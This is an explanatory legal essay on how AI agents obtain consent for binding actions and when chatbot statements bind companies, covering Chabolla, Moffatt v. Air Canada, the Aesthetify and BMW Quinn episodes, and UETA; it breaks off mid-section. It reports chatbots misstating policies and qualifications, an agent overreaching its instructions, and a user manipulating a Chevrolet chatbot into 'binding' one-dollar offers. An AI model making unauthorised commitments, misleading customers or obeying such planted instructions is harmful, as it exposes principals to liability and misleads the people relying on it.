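# How an AI agent should obtain and record valid consent before binding actions

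## What valid consent requires

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that does things for people as well as writing text. It fills in forms, sends messages, pays bills and clicks buttons on websites. Most of these acts have no legal effect, but a *binding action* creates, changes or gives up a legal right or duty, as a purchase, a sign-up or a waiver does. A binding action requires someone's consent, which lawyers define in more than one way.

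The *principal* is the person or company the agent acts for, and the *counterparty* is the other side of the deal. Agents take binding actions in two settings. In the first, a user sends an agent to deal with a business, for instance to book a hotel. The user is the principal, and the main worry is whether the user agreed to what the agent accepted. In the second, a business uses an agent to sell to its customers or handle their refunds. The business is the principal and the agent collects the customer's agreement, but the agent's promises can also commit the business, as happened in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

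The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has split the subject in roughly the same way. It published a research report on agents and consumers and separate guidance for businesses that use agents on 9 March 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). The guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), holds a business responsible if its agent does something illegal. *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that the business is responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent.

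Suppose a user makes a request that sounds trivial: "sign me up for the free trial at the gym near my office". The agent finds the gym's sign-up page, where one click would complete the sign-up. After the 14-day trial, the user would owe a $25 joining fee and $39 a month for at least 12 months, or at least $493 in total. The membership terms also contain a liability waiver, by which the member gives up claims against the gym over injuries, and an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The user mentioned none of these terms and may not know about them.

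### When a click counts as agreement

A contract forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. Courts judge acceptance by *assent*, meaning outward conduct that a reasonable observer would take as agreement to the terms, rather than by what the accepting person privately thought. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) illustrates this objective standard with the murder of Thomas Becket. Four barons heard Henry II of England wish aloud that somebody would rid him of Becket, and they killed the archbishop. Henry protested that he had never meant it. In Kleinberger's analysis, the barons were still his agents because they had reasonably taken his words as consent. The example concerns agency, but Kleinberger notes that modern contract law takes the same approach.

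This standard does not require the person to read the terms. In California, conduct shows assent if the person meant to do the act and had reason to know that the other side might infer agreement from it. English law is similar. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), a note by the law firm Cripps, explains that the seller must give the buyer a fair chance to see the terms, and that a buyer who ignores this chance has still agreed.

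The law protects people who don't read the terms by requiring notice, and online, notice depends on how the page looks. US lawyers classify web pages by how they present terms and obtain agreement. A browsewrap puts the terms behind a link somewhere on the page and treats use of the site as acceptance. Courts mostly refuse to enforce it. A clickwrap requires the user to tick a box or press "I agree", and courts routinely enforce it. A scrollwrap also makes the user scroll through the whole text first. Many sign-up and checkout pages use a sign-in wrap, which falls somewhere between these types. A line of text near the button states that pressing it means accepting the linked terms.

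US courts apply a two-part test to sign-in wraps. The page must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the person must then do something that unambiguously shows agreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, set out the test in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) and again weeks later in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025).

*Chabolla* is close to the gym example. ClassPass sells packaged access to gyms and fitness classes. In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla bought a plan at $39 for the first month and $79 a month afterwards. She later sued over renewal charges, and ClassPass tried to send the case to arbitration under a clause in its linked terms. Two of the three judges held that she had never agreed to those terms. She had passed through three screens that mentioned them:

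- The first screen stated that clicking "Continue" meant agreement, but in the smallest type on the page and below a Facebook button that she had no reason to look at. That failed on notice.
- The second read "By signing up you agree", and its only button was labelled "Continue". Nothing told her that continuing was signing up.
- The third read "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labelled "Redeem now", with no explanation of what pressing it would mean.

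The majority refused to treat the three screens together as adequate notice, writing that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one." Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought this absurdly strict because Chabolla had seen the notice and clicked past it three times, and knew the plan would renew at $79. The court decided only that the arbitration clause did not bind Chabolla, and left for later whether ClassPass had charged her lawfully.

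The majority also considered what kind of deal the user thought she was making. Someone opening an account expects an ongoing relationship governed by terms. A California court had earlier reasoned that someone starting a free trial is less likely to look for them. ClassPass had made the kind of deal unclear by selling a "membership" with "no commitments", so the majority treated the context as neutral. A gym that advertises a free trial and follows it with a year's contract creates the same uncertainty.

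The test is stable, but its results are hard to predict. In April 2026, federal trial judge William Orrick considered similar ClassPass screens in *Blackburn v. ClassPass* (2026) and sent the case to arbitration. One of his grounds for distinguishing the cases was a bold heading that read "Sign up". Law professor Eric Goldman compares the state of the law to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose rules change during play (*Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation*, 2026). He also points out that the judge made repeated findings about what consumers would notice without citing any evidence about consumers.

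Other courts have split as well. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) reviews three recent decisions. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, small grey text under two big red subscription buttons did not bind the subscriber. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, a notice just below a "Calculate your FREE results" button did bind the user, though the court called the notice's visibility a close question. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, an app's 2019 screen failed because it never told users which action meant acceptance, while its 2025 screen, with an explicit "I agree" button, succeeded. Proskauer sees no real conflict, since the screens and the state law both differed. That is a fair reading of the cases, but it gives little help to anyone who must decide in advance whether a particular page will hold up. The party that wants to enforce the term must prove agreement.

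### Whose agreement it is

In the gym example, the agent clicks the button instead of the user, so something has to make that click count as the user's. For human go-betweens, agency law does this. Kleinberger imagines that Hadley claims Baxendale's clerk agreed to a contract on Baxendale's behalf. Hadley has to show both that the clerk's words count as Baxendale's under agency law and that those words, treated as Baxendale's own, are enough to make a contract under contract law.

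A program cannot itself be an agent in this legal sense, as Kleinberger states flatly. Cripps prefers to call an AI system an instrument through which the user acts. US statutes on "electronic agents" solve much of this problem through *attribution*, the rule that treats what a machine did as the act of a particular person or company. Proskauer stresses in an analysis of those statutes that ordinary contract law still determines whether a contract exists and on what terms. Agency law remains useful because it is the best-developed account of how much permission one person has given another to act.

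Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the standard US statement of the rule, an agent has *actual authority* when, at the moment of acting, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act done. The gym user's message is better read as not giving authority for a 12-month contract. There is an argument that it did, because the commentary on Trans-Lex, a collection of transnational commercial law principles, says authority normally extends to whatever is reasonably necessary for the principal's purpose, and the gym offers no trial without the membership. But the user wrote "free". A human assistant sent on this errand would surely call back before committing the boss to $493, and one who didn't could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the boss wanted the contract.

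*Apparent authority* can bind the principal even when the agent lacks actual authority. It arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a counterparty to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. The agent's own assurances are not enough. A company that puts a chatbot on its website under its own logo has done much to create that belief in its customers. The gym user has done less. The gym sees a name, an email address and a working payment card, and it is debatable how far those count as the user's own words or conduct.

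Apparent authority protects the counterparty but does not excuse the agent. Under the Restatement, an agent must stay within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions, whatever outsiders believe. An agent can therefore bind its principal to a deal it had no right to make. *Overreach* is an action that goes beyond what the principal asked for or would have allowed.

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterward, which is called *ratification*. The act then binds the principal as if it had been authorized from the start. Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, explains in *Ratification* that this approval counts only if the principal knows all the material facts and it is clear which act the principal is approving. She discusses *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled his client's accident claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with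 the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping it. The court refused to treat this as clear ratification because nothing the client signed had said that keeping the money would ratify the settlement.

By the same reasoning, the gym user who works out for ten days believing the trial is free has ratified nothing beyond the trial. If the user learns about the 12-month term and keeps using the gym without objecting, the gym has a stronger case, because consent can be inferred when someone keeps a benefit with full knowledge of where it came from.

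### Informed consent and the material-risk standard

Consent in medicine has stricter requirements. Writers on medical ethics usually divide consent into five elements, all of which appear in two judgments that shaped the law: the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) in the United States and the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

- *Capacity*: the person is an adult of sound mind, able to make the decision.
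- *Disclosure*: someone has told the person what matters to the decision, including the alternatives.
- *Understanding*: the information came in a form the person could follow, with a real effort to get it across.
- *Voluntariness*: nobody imposed the choice or pressed the person into it.
- *Authorization*: the person then gave permission. A doctor who operates without it may commit battery.

Most litigation over consent has concerned disclosure, because somebody has to decide what is worth telling. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when his surgeon, Dr. Spence, recommended a spinal operation for his back pain without mentioning that about one in a hundred such operations leads to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether it was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation." The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. Hours later he was paralysed from the waist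 down, and he still needed crutches years afterwards. Canterbury sued. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court sent it back for a jury to decide.

The D.C. Circuit adopted a materiality test, under which a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably attach significance to it. Probability and severity both count, so a very small chance of death or serious disability may qualify. Doctors need not mention dangers that everyone knows about. Most American courts at the time measured a doctor's disclosure by what other doctors customarily disclosed, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that standard because it left the patient's right to decide in the hands of the profession. It also rejected "full" disclosure as unrealistic.

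*Montgomery* brought UK law to a similar position and added to it. Nadine Montgomery was small and diabetic, and was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not tell her that diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10 percent chance of the baby's shoulders sticking during delivery. The shoulders stuck, and the baby was deprived of oxygen for 12 minutes and developed cerebral palsy. The lower courts had focused on the tiny chance of grave injury to the baby, but the UK Supreme Court held that the shoulders sticking was itself an emergency any mother would want to know about. It adopted a two-part test from an Australian case about a woman already blind in one eye who faced a small risk to the other. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor is or should be aware that this particular patient would.

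Applied to contracts, the test defines a *material term* as one that would matter to a reasonable person, or to this particular user, in deciding whether to agree. The $493 and the 12-month minimum term are material to nearly anyone. The waiver might matter most to a user with a bad knee. An agent that can read its user's calendar and email will often have reason to know such things. If the calendar shows a move to another city in four months, the minimum term matters much more to that user than to most people.

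Spence defended his silence by saying that mentioning paralysis might deter patients from surgery they needed. Montgomery's obstetrician similarly said that women told about the shoulder risk would ask for a caesarean. The UK judges treated the obstetrician's defence as evidence against her, because it showed she knew that the information would affect the decision. A product team that leaves the joining fee out of its agent's summary because users would abandon the sign-up also knows that the fee would affect their decision.

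Critics of the *Montgomery* approach argue that some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear a list of risks, that consultations are too short, and that the rule leads to defensive practice and unpredictable lawsuits. The time objection is stronger for AI agents, since people use them to save time. The court answered in part that a patient may decline to hear the risks, and that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature. The doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the risks, but does not have to guarantee that the patient understood them.

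### Why an agent may need to meet both standards

If the gym's page is clear and its button is properly labelled, contract law can hold a person to terms they never read. But under the standard in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*, that person has not given informed consent if they did not know about the joining fee or the minimum term.

The relationship between the parties explains the difference. Contract law assumes that they deal at arm's length, each looking after its own interests. The D.C. Circuit held doctors to heavier obligations than an arm's-length deal carries because patients trust and depend on them for information they can get almost nowhere else. The user and the gym are at arm's length, but the user and the agent are not, because the agent has read the page and the user hasn't. Whatever the user learns about the deal before the click will probably come from the agent.

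Parts of agency law already recognize this. DeMott explains that ratification requires the principal to know the material facts. Similarly, under the Restatement, an agent who wants permission for conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a commission from the gym, must act in good faith and disclose every fact it should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The principal may say that he does not wish to know, as in *Montgomery*.

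For an agent acting for a user, informed consent is mostly a design standard, since none of this amounts to a general legal duty to obtain it for every purchase. DeMott says that ordinary authority can be broad and need not be given deal by deal, and people send assistants out for groceries without a briefing. The medical standard was also built for bodily injuries, many of them permanent, and a gym contract has lower stakes. The standard is still worth adopting because, without it, the gym charges $64 on day 15 for the joining fee and the first month, and a user who asked for something free finds that the agent has signed them up for a year.

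Informed consent alone isn't enough either, particularly for a business. Suppose the gym's own sales agent explains the price, the minimum term and the waiver in plain words, and the customer understands them all. The customer then presses a button marked "Continue", but nothing in the conversation or on the screen has indicated that pressing it means accepting the terms. The customer had actual notice, which is as good as conspicuous notice, but did not unambiguously show agreement. On the reasoning in *Chabolla*, the gym may therefore be unable to enforce its arbitration clause. Conversely, a bold "I agree" box after a misleading sales pitch may satisfy the two-part test and still break UK consumer law, which, as Lewis Silkin notes, requires that customers have the information they need for an informed decision and are not misled.

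## When a company's chatbot binds the company

A wrong answer from a company's agent can cost the company money. If a gym's chatbot tells a customer that the joining fee is refundable when it isn't, the gym may have to refund it anyway. The best-known ruling on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

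Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip.

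Moffatt bought a full-fare ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting, in his words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." He called the argument remarkable because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

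Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal claim, so Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. This is a tort, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract, and it has five elements:

- *Duty of care*: Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer, so it had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.
- *A misleading statement*: the chatbot's reply contradicted the policy on the linked page.
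- *Negligence*: Air Canada answered that the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers found that it had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another.
- *Reasonable reliance*: Moffatt had no way of knowing which part of the site was right.
- *Loss*: Moffatt claimed that they would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Rivers believed this because Moffatt had looked into the cheaper fares beforehand and then pursued the refund as the chatbot had described.

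An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way. Rivers added taxes and charges, and set the result against what Moffatt had paid. The difference was $650.88 in Canadian dollars. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the airline owed $812.02. (The two tickets actually add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an arithmetic slip.)

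Rivers never found that the parties had made a contract on the chatbot's terms. The award was worth nearly as much as the chatbot had promised, and McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) describes the tribunal as having enforced that promise. The distinction matters in other cases because a company can defend a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care, and a customer who lost nothing by relying on the statement has no claim. Under a contract, the customer can demand what the company promised, even if the company was careful.

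The ruling also rests on limited evidence. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, under relaxed rules of evidence, with an employee representing the airline. Air Canada gave him no information about its chatbot, so he found the airline careless without evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot. The airline also relied on its tariff, the document that contains its terms of carriage, but never supplied the relevant part, and Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Another scholar, in the thread that Daly (2024) continued, wondered whether the missing terms included an entire agreement clause, which limits the deal to the written contract. The scholar also wondered whether such a clause would be enforceable against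 a consumer, which nobody has had to decide.

### Later disputes over promises and claims

Few courts have had the chance to follow *Moffatt*. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States by June 2026. In the closest US ruling, *Smith v. Substack*, a federal magistrate judge in California rejected a customer's claim over assurances from the customer-service chatbot of Substack, a publishing platform. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) answers "Maybe, but not in this particular case".

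A Chinese court held in December 2025 that a chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind its developer. A man named Liang had asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he produced evidence against it, according to Sixth Tone, the app offered compensation if its information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, although the app had mentioned 100,000. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) summarizes the judgment, which neither side appealed. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legal promise of its own, that the app was not the developer's agent or messenger, and that nothing showed the developer had set it up to communicate an intention to pay. It also held that Liang could not reasonably rely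 on the app's statement.

This reasoning protects a shop with a chatbot much less than it protects the developer of a general chat app. Compensating people for wrong answers about universities was not part of the developer's business, whereas a shop that deploys an agent to quote its prices intends to communicate those prices. The agent is also doing the job the shop gave it, which strengthens a customer's argument that it had apparent authority.

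No court ruled on the closest recent example of that situation. In 2026 a man named Giacomelli contacted BMW Toronto about selling back his 2021 BMW X3 and exchanged texts with the dealership's chatbot, Quinn. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that Quinn offered $27,162.79. Giacomelli countered with $28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable". Moments after Quinn suggested that he come in that afternoon to lock in the deal, an employee called to withdraw the offer and explained that Quinn was a chatbot. It had confused the balance of his car loan with the dealership's purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026). The dealership reinstated the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

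A court might well have ruled for the dealership, because "Sounds reasonable" is weak evidence of a final agreement, particularly when the buyer hasn't seen the car. But the dealership had let a named representative quote an exact price and book the appointment, so it would have had to argue against the impression it had created.

Consumer law can hold a company responsible for what its chatbot says even if there is no contract and no customer has lost money. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, in a case brought by a consumer association under the law against misleading commercial practices. The company's chatbot had been asked whether its managing directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered to book an appointment, but neither man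 had that qualification.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that the material supplied to it contained nothing false about the doctors' qualifications. The court held that the chatbot's answers were still the company's own commercial conduct, because the chatbot was a technical means of communication over which Aesthetify had enough control. The main evidence of control was that, after the association complained, the company had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. A prompt fix can therefore be used against a company, although leaving the chatbot unchanged would hardly have helped Aesthetify. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a more lenient standard, since customers were bound to ask about qualifications.

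The court banned the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awarded the association €260 in costs for its warning letter. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final and an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice as allowed.

American officials have taken a similar position. Katie Hass, who directs Utah's consumer protection division, says in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that a company cannot excuse deceptive practices by saying "the chatbot did it." California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that they may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that the plaintiff was partly at fault.

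### The Munich ruling on Google

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich went further in attributing AI output to a company, in a case that involved no promise. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had associated a German publishing house with subscription traps and other dubious practices. The court granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable (LG München I, 2026). The summaries presented information in their own words and structure, and connected the publisher to other firms in a way that none of the linked pages did. The court therefore treated them as Google's own statements and denied Google the protection that German law gives search engines that merely list other people's pages.

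The publisher wanted to stop Google's statements about it and had not relied on anything Google told it. The ruling therefore supports the view that a company is responsible for what its system generates, but it doesn't help decide whether a generated promise creates a contract. The ruling may also not last. Reuters reported on 12 June in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) that Google had announced an appeal, which appears to be still pending.

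### Which defences work

The weakest defence is that the right information was available elsewhere. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy in the same reply that misstated it, and the airline still lost. Aesthetify also tried this defence, pointing to accurate profiles of the doctors on its site. When Google pointed to the links beside its summaries, LG München I responded that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it.

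Disclaimers have a mixed record in court. In Liang's case, the developer had put AI notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and the court counted them in the developer's favour. The Hamm judges rejected Aesthetify's argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. They thought that many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. LG München I made much the same point about Google, but also observed that the summaries did not indicate that they might be unreliable, so a visible warning might still help a company.

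None of these rulings decided whether an "AI can make mistakes" notice under a shop's chat window would defeat the claim of a customer who relied on a quoted price. It probably shouldn't count for much, because the shop is inviting customers to use the answers while disowning them. If the notice is hidden in linked terms, the customer may also never have agreed to those terms, as in *Chabolla*. A specific notice is more likely to protect the shop. If the chat window states that the assistant cannot agree prices and that staff confirm every offer in writing, a customer can hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the assistant had authority to close the deal.

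Obvious mistake is a better defence to a contract claim. Contract law generally doesn't let customers hold a company to an offer they knew was a mistake, and many courts extend this to mistakes the customer had reason to know about. (When programs make the deal on both sides, it is harder to decide whose knowledge counts, which was the problem in Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2*.) The standard example is from December 2023, when a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything he wrote and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then proposed to buy a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer did not sell him the car, and no court considered the matter. He would almost certainly have lost, because no reasonable observer would think the exchange was a serious sale and he could not claim to have relied on an answer he had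 told the chatbot to give.

Most disputes will be less clear than that. The BMW offer looked like an ordinary price for a used car, and Giacomelli had no obvious way to know that it came from the wrong database field. Customers may also bargain by making a counteroffer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal article which argues that businesses should stand behind their chatbots, cites a case that falls somewhere in between. According to an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, a British company's chat assistant invented an 80 percent discount, and the customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. A discount that large is suspicious, but shops do hold clearance sales. It would matter whether the customer had asked for a discount or had spent an hour extracting one, and the company would need the full conversation to show which. The Hamm court expressly left open whether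 a company is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions.

### What the agent may promise by itself

These defences are too uncertain for a company to rely on when it designs a sales agent, so it should decide in advance what the agent may promise. It can reasonably let the agent act alone on promises it would honour without complaint even if they turned out to be wrong. These include booking a viewing, or giving a refund that the written policy already allows and that is below a fixed amount. The company can set that amount according to how much it is willing to lose on errors.

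The agent should check statements about prices, discounts, eligibility, deadlines, refund conditions and staff qualifications against a current source before the customer sees them. In *Moffatt*, comparing the draft reply with the page it linked to would have exposed the contradiction. That check would not have been enough for Aesthetify, whose source material apparently contained no error for the chatbot to repeat. So if the source doesn't answer the question, the agent should say it doesn't know and offer to find out. When it does answer, it should also give the customer the wording it relied on, so that both sides have the same terms.

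A person should take over when the price is negotiable, the customer wants an exception to the policy, or the deal would settle a legal claim. A person should also take over when the customer disputes what the agent said earlier or seems to be dictating its answers. BMW Toronto now reserves buyback deals like Giacomelli's for humans, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026). The handover has to come before the agent names a figure; at BMW Toronto, a human stepped in only after the customer had a written offer.

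A chatbot also needs to hand customers over to someone who can see the conversation and has the power to honour or correct what the agent promised. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or else call them back. Speed matters most when the promise was wrong, because a customer who learns the truth before buying has not yet lost anything by relying on the promise. Moffatt applied for the refund the day before the flight home, but Air Canada did not admit until February that the chatbot's answer was misleading.

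## When an AI agent's click binds its user

The rules that bind a company to its software's actions also apply to customers. When a user's agent presses the sign-up button on a gym's website, US law by default treats the click as the user's. The statutes behind this rule date from 1999 and 2000, when such software followed fixed instructions, and they leave several questions open about agents that make their own choices.

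### How US law attributes the click

By Proskauer's count, every US state except New York has adopted a model statute, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. It has rules for an "electronic agent", meaning a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that fills in a form and submits it fits this wording. So does the gym's sign-up page, since the drafters gave an online bookshop's order system as an example.

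Under Section 14, a contract may form through the interaction of two such programs "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The gym user therefore can't escape the contract merely by showing that no human was thinking about one when the agent clicked. The drafters explained in their official comment that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine."

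Ordinary contract law still governs the rest, so the gym has to show that its page gave proper notice. Section 14 also covers deals between a human and a program, where it refers to actions that the human "knows or has reason to know" will complete the deal. It has no matching phrase for deals between two programs, so it doesn't specify what the user's agent must have known.

Section 9 of UETA provides the basis for attributing an agent's click to its user. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and UETA's drafters wrote that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which they called the person's tool. In their example, an owner programs a computer to order goods when inventory data falls within certain parameters. The computer's purchase order is the owner's act, just as if an employee with authority had typed the owner's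 name. Both orders stay within limits that the owner set. The drafters gave no example of a computer ordering outside those limits, and they stressed that section 9 does not alter existing rules on attribution.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, as quoted by Proskauer, a contract does not lose its effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts must use other law to decide when an action is attributable. UETA takes precedence over E-SIGN in most states, but E-SIGN matters more in New York, whose own electronic-signature statute does not mention electronic agents.

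UETA's drafters assumed that programs could act only within preset instructions, but they wrote that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to fit such programs. The drafters did not suggest whether this autonomy should make users more or less responsible for their software.

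### The nearest court decision

No court appears to have decided whether terms that an AI agent accepted bind its user. The nearest decision is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and won a preliminary injunction, which the Ninth Circuit overturned on 4 August 2026. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the users, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

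The judges limited their holding to computer access and noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. They did not say that the user who visits the shop is also the one who buys, though the inference would be a short one. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that tort or contract claims remain possible, and that the result could differ if the AI company's own systems communicated with the website.

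In comments published with McCarthy's post, Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does to help its users' agents. He writes that a provider that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" will become the legally relevant actor. He also points to a footnote in which the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A user who has accepted terms that ban shopping agents might therefore breach them by sending an agent to make a purchase.

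### Whether the instruction or the click is the acceptance

In an ordinary online purchase, one person sees the terms and presses the button. When an agent makes the purchase, the user may give a general instruction days before the agent finds a seller, and may never see the checkout page. The law firm FBT Gibbons asks which event then counts as acceptance, with possibilities including the instruction, a standing setting, an approval in the chat, the agent's click and the payment authorization.

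Whether the user's instruction or the agent's click counts as acceptance affects which terms are in the contract. If the gym user accepted by writing "sign me up for the free trial", the contract is unlikely to contain a 12-month term that the user had not seen. If the agent's click was the acceptance, the contract contains the terms the page properly presented at that moment, including any the gym had changed since the user's instruction.

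In most cases, the agent's click is a better candidate for acceptance than the user's earlier instruction. An acceptance has to respond to an offer, and the gym user gave the instruction before seeing any offer from the gym. The user also gave it to the agent, and the gym never saw it. The instruction gave the agent permission to make a deal but didn't itself make one, though it is still important evidence of what the user allowed the agent to do.

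But if the user has already read the gym's page and tells the agent to take that particular plan, or approves the plan in the chat just before the click, the agent only delivers the user's decision. FBT Gibbons advises companies to choose one event as the act of assent and design the system around it. That is sensible, but a company can't turn a vague instruction into agreement to unseen terms by calling it an acceptance.

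It gets harder to infer that the user assented as the agent makes more of the choices. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a household shopping agent that replaces a product with an equivalent one from a shop whose terms turn the purchase into a subscription. The user may well have let the agent pick the product, but it is much harder to infer that they agreed to keep paying for it.

### Notice that only the agent saw

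US courts ask whether a page gave reasonably conspicuous notice to a human reader. An AI agent may read the page differently. If it works from the underlying code, it can read pale grey type as easily as bold type, and it can read a long linked document in seconds.

A court could treat the user as knowing what the AI agent read, since agency law generally imputes to a principal what a human agent learns while doing the job. Alternatively, the court could treat the AI agent as a tool with no knowledge to impute, and ask what a human customer would have learned from the page.

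It seems fairer to ask whether the terms would bind a human customer than to treat the user as knowing whatever the agent read. Otherwise, a gym could enforce terms in type too small to bind any human customer, merely because this customer used software. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026), a federal judge refused in August 2026 to enforce xAI's inconspicuous terms against a user of its Grok chatbot. Such terms should not become enforceable because an agent filled in the form. The gym loses nothing it was entitled to, since it has to design its page for humans anyway.

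But this approach is hard on the user when the page is clear, because the notice counts even if no human looked at it. FBT Gibbons thinks such users could argue procedural unconscionability more strongly than ordinary online customers can. Courts may refuse to enforce a very unfair contract if one party had no meaningful choice about its terms. Companies usually reply that the customer had a chance to read the terms, which is less convincing if the customer was never at the checkout.

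The gym could answer that the user chose not to be present when the agent clicked. The user's argument is therefore strongest when the agent gave the user no practical way to see the terms before the click. Even then, courts generally look for unfairness in the terms themselves as well, and a gym fee of $39 a month is not outrageous.

Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) generally binds someone who uses an electronic agent, whether or not they reviewed the terms. But someone who deals with an electronic agent is not bound unless a person representing them could have reviewed the terms beforehand. The gym user does both, because the gym's website is also an electronic agent. A readable web page would probably satisfy the second rule, but terms that two programs exchange in a format no ordinary person can read might not.

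### When the agent exceeds its instructions

In a hypothetical from Proskauer, a user asks an agent for running shoes under $100, and the agent buys a £250 pair from the UK. The user never wanted those shoes, but the shop has done nothing wrong. Lawyers have proposed three ways to deal with such a purchase.

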